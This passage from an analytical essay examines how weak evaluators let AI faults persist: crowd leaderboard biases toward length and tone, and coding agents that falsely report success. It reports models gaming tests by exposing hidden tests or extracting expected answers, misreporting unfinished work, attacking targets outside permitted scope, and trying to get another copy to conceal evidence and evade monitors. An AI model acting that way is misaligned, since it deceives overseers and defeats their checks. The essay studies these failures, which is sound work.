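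OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of emotional reliance in long conversations with simulated users, whose messages depend on the model's previous replies. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model from the same year. Such tests reflect how dependency develops more closely than a fixed list of messages does. But their results can't be compared directly with the 2025 sycophancy scores, so it is uncertain whether flattery itself kept declining.

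### Leaderboards decided by votes

Chatbot Arena, the website whose data Wen and colleagues used for their general reward model, ranks models by visitors' votes. Developers care about the ranking, so the voters act as evaluators even when a developer doesn't train on their votes directly.

By 2024, some models' positions no longer matched people's experience of using them. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the research group behind the site asked why the small GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. Its explanation was that voters reward long and heavily formatted answers. To separate this from quality, LMSYS added a term to the formula that turns votes into scores:

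P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + γz))

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models, z is the difference in style between their answers, and γ is the influence of that difference on voters. For length, z is based on the difference in length between the answers, divided by their combined length. A difference of 20 tokens therefore matters a lot when the answers are 20 and 40 tokens long, and hardly at all when they are 500 and 520.

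Length had by far the largest effect, with a γ of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. If one unit of z is one standard deviation, as is usual in such regressions, a model whose answer is longer by that amount beats an equally strong model about 56% of the time. This advantage is small in a single vote, but it affects the ranking because the leading models are so close together. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

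LMSYS warned that the method relies on observation alone. Working through a problem step by step makes an answer longer and often better, so removing the effect of length may also remove some real quality. Preferring length isn't necessarily a mistake, as Stiennon and colleagues' summaries showed.

Still, some votes rest on false beliefs. Surge AI, which sells human evaluation and so has an interest in criticising free votes, describes a voter who preferred an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The losing answer was correct that the rectangular pan has almost twice the area.

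### After the correction for style

The correction changed the ranking but not how people vote, so a developer who trains on raw votes still rewards length. A developer who wants to rank high on the corrected leaderboard can look for other traits that voters favour and that the correction doesn't yet account for.

In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, and it reached second place, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Users quickly noticed that the public version, when it came out, lacked the ranked version's expressive, emoji-filled style. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the votes, which showed longer, more formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Willison (2025)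 quotes LMArena as complaining that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model for human preference. The public version then ranked well behind the leading models, as *Meta’s Maverick AI Falls Short in LM Arena Benchmark Rankings* reports.

The model's developers apparently aimed to impress voters, though the model need not have had that aim. The case is therefore evidence about how developers can win voters over, and only indirectly about what ordinary training produces. It came to light because people could compare the two versions. If Meta had released the experimental version to everyone, its style would have been less conspicuous.

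LMArena next corrected for tone. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* gives a coefficient of 0.0285 for very positive answers and −0.0258 for neutral ones, but the coefficient for length is still much larger, at 0.2381. LMArena found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Emoji made almost no difference once the analysis included tone, so a rule against emoji would not have corrected for what voters were responding to.

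These corrections do not cover other traits. In a draft paper on how people choose between models, Caoui finds that the answers of OpenAI's and Google's models have become more assertive over time, while those of Anthropic's have stayed about the same. This might be relocation, since confident answers are likely to win votes. It might equally be that the models have improved and have more reason to be confident, or that their developers deliberately chose a more assertive personality. Telling these explanations apart would require checking whether the assertive answers are correct as often as their tone implies.

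The correction has spread to other leaderboards. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) adjusts for length, formatting and how long an answer takes to load. OpenAI adjusts its medical benchmarks for length, because longer answers have more chances to meet the marking criteria. On its benchmark for clinicians, the adjustment lowers GPT-5.5's score from 57.2 to 51.8.

New faults have kept appearing in the votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records two corrections in May 2026, after the site began inserting comparisons into ordinary chats. In these comparisons, voters favoured the answer on the left, and also answers from the company whose model they had already been talking to. Since June 2026, a separate leaderboard has ranked agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) partly by what happens during the work, such as whether users download the files or express disapproval.

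Measures of behaviour can be flawed too. One used by Arena counted how often a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit. Arena found the flaw because the newest models needed fewer corrections and got no credit for it. In September 2026 it changed the measure to count every turn it could judge. It reports no sign that any model had exploited the flaw. In October it announced an index of failures that includes "deceptive completion", where an agent makes unfinished work look finished.

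### Coding agents that report success

Tests are often the first evaluator of a coding agent. The agent can pass them without doing the task, for example by finding the expected answers, or it can fail at the task and tell the user that it succeeded. In its system cards, OpenAI has mostly measured these false reports, while outside testers have measured the cheating.

In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI acknowledges that o3, its previous reasoning model, sometimes claimed to have completed work that it hadn't. OpenAI attributes such behaviour partly to training in which tricking a fallible grader earned a high reward. To correct this, it gave GPT-5 tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded the model for admitting this. Some coding tasks needed network access that wasn't available, some tools returned only errors, and some questions referred to a missing image.

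This is a clever way to get round a weak evaluator. The developers put the obstacle there themselves, so they know that any claim of success is false, and the grader doesn't need to inspect the work. The repair also rewards honest admissions of failure, as the threshold calculation suggests for tasks that a model can't do.

| How often the model failed to be honest about a task it couldn't do | o3 | GPT-5 (reasoning version) |
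|---|---|---|
| Coding task with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |
| Unanswerable questions from a public benchmark | 56% | 47% |

The last row gives the share of unanswerable questions that the model didn't decline to answer. It shows the smallest improvement and comes from the test that least resembles the training tasks. Because the measures differ, this is only a hint that the repair worked best on obstacles the developers had thought of.

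OpenAI also had another model monitor GPT-5's reasoning in a large sample of conversations typical of real use. The monitor flagged about 2.1% of responses as deceptive, compared with 4.8% for o3. On labelled conversations, it caught 84% of the deceptive responses and 81% of its flags were correct, though the 81% may not hold in ordinary use, where deception is rarer. The measure also covers only replies that misrepresent the model's reasoning or actions, so the monitor has no contradiction to detect when the same mistake appears in both the reasoning and the answer.

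### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

In June 2026, cheating made OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol almost impossible to measure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would take. The evaluation uses more than 100 tasks, with lengths from a few minutes to a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. On one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. On another, Sol extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

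| How METR treats a run with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Far beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, so an evaluator who missed the cheating would have badly overestimated the model. Leaving out the suspect runs didn't solve the problem, because it removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR adds that the wording of prompts and instructions may affect how much a model cheats.

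About ten weeks later, OpenAI reported a large improvement in GPT-6 Astra. In coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty, Sol gave misleading final reports four times as often as Astra. When the search tool was missing, Sol failed to say so ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI also reran 54,218 of its staff's past coding tasks on both models, using simulated tools. A monitor flagged minor or moderate misbehaviour in 19.46% of Sol's runs and 13.62% of Astra's. The kinds of flag that became less common included deception and exploiting the reward.

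These results don't form a single trend, because the tests of 2025 and 2026 used different tasks and graders, and OpenAI advises against comparing most scores across cards. False reports fell from o3 to GPT-5, METR then found record cheating in a later model, and OpenAI measured another fall from Sol to Astra. The first repair evidently didn't remove the wider class of behaviour, though it was aimed at false reports and METR was mainly counting exploits. Results for Anthropic's models are more encouraging on one benchmark, since *EvilGenie* found less cheating among the company's newer reasoning models.

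A good result on one test didn't always carry over to the next. OpenAI set very hard hacking challenges and planted a shortcut outside the permitted target. At its highest reasoning setting, Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. But when the UK's AI Security Institute simulated difficult challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. This fell to 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly. Astra's reasoning often included discussion of whether the environment was simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much that influenced the model's actions. Such attacks mainly break rules rather than mislead an evaluator, but they are relevant to how far a repair generalises.

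### When the reasoning names the cheat

Sol's behaviour is poor evidence about deception without intent. METR observed Sol reasoning a good deal about the test environment, and in some incidents OpenAI shared, Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* also describes Sol's attempts to hide what it had done. Hiding evidence because someone may look for it is much closer to strategic deception.

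The false reports of o3 and GPT-5 are harder to classify. If a model acknowledges in its reasoning that a tool failed and then claims success, it had the correct information, but it may not have aimed to create a false belief. The same is true of the shopping assistants that contradicted their own product tables. However, Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that in 48% of samples, GPT-5 considered how its work would be graded. This doesn't show that GPT-5 was trying to fool a grader, but it makes it harder to assume that its false reports were unintentional.

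METR finds Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would notice worse faults. METR says it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer visible faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

Astra shows fewer faults than Sol, but its reasoning is also less revealing. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely to write down incriminating information and better able to control what it writes. It sometimes evaded monitors when OpenAI told it to. In the rerun coding tasks, its reasoning showed awareness that it might be in a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. With those cases excluded, the most serious flags were still about 57% less common for Astra than for Sol. The simplest explanation is that Astra behaves better in such tasks. But when its reasoning mentions no aim to mislead, that is weaker evidence that it has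 no such aim than it would be for an earlier model.

| | GPT-4o update | Crowd leaderboard | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's weakness | Quick ratings favour agreement | Voters favour length, formatting and a positive tone | Graders accept false claims, and tests have exploitable gaps |
| How people noticed | Complaints from users, after testers' unease | Rankings that clashed with experience | Inspection of runs and reasoning |
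| Time to repair | About five days to withdraw, over three months to a retrained successor | Start unclear, first correction in August 2024, others since | Still under way after more than a year |
| Did it recur? | Rarer in GPT-5, no comparable later scores | Yes, through other biases | Yes, in GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Did the reasoning state the aim? | No written reasoning | Voters judge only answers | Sometimes |
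| Intentless? | Probably | Plausibly, but developers also optimised for votes | Unclear for o3 and GPT-5, doubtful for Sol |

### Why known cases look correctable

All of these cases are known because somebody noticed them, so the record over-represents faults that people can correct. Pessimists expect the correction loop to fail at the noticing step.

Suppose that released models have 100 misleading behaviours, 50 obvious and 50 subtle. People notice 45 of the obvious ones and repair 40, but notice only 5 of the subtle ones and repair 1. Anyone who studies the 50 known cases will find that developers repaired 41 of them, or 82%. However, developers repaired only 41% of all 100 behaviours and 2% of the subtle ones.

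The public record also understates how often faults are repaired. OpenAI wrote at length about GPT-4o because the failure was public, while a fault that a tester quickly catches and fixes rarely gets a report. Counting those repairs would raise the overall repair rate but wouldn't reveal anything about the subtle faults that nobody has found. The record is therefore most informative about the cases on which optimists and pessimists already agree.

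Developers also affect what outsiders learn. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but asks readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Even tests can select for errors that users notice. To measure factual errors, OpenAI gave Astra conversations in which users had flagged a mistake by an earlier model. Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol and was much less likely to repeat the flagged one. This is progress on errors people can see. OpenAI also counted errors that users hadn't flagged, but only in conversations where they had flagged another.

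People miss many errors even when they are looking for them. For the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI compared an AI grader that could search the web with people who checked the same claims. The grader and the people agreed 75% of the time, and when OpenAI examined the disagreements, it was usually the grader that had correctly found an error. Random samples of ordinary use, such as those behind the sycophancy figures for GPT-5, avoid the bias towards faults that people notice, but only if the graders can recognise the other faults too.

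### What users can and can't notice

Users notice an error quickly when it affects them soon and they can connect the effect with the answer they got. They can see flattery in the reply itself, and they soon find a bug that crashes a program on its first real input. One voter who believed a wrong answer about cake pans would have discovered the error when pouring the batter, but voted before baking.

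Other errors take months to discover, and often someone else has to find them. A coding agent might write a program that passes its tests but silently drops the records of customers whose names contain an accent. Nobody learns of it until one of those customers complains, and by then the developer may no longer connect the fault with the agent. An invented source in a report goes unnoticed until a reader tries to look it up.

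Some errors may never come to light because nothing contradicts them. If a chatbot summarises the tax rules and leaves out a deduction, the user pays too much and has no reason to suspect it. A person who asks an idle question about history and gets a confident wrong answer will go on believing it, and both users would probably rate the answers they received positively.

Having more users helps uncover only the errors that at least a few of them can recognise. If one user in 10,000 would spot a mistake and a million people encounter it, about 100 could report it. But an omission that no user can spot will produce no complaints, however many people encounter it. To find it, someone has to look up the right answer for a conversation that nobody complained about.
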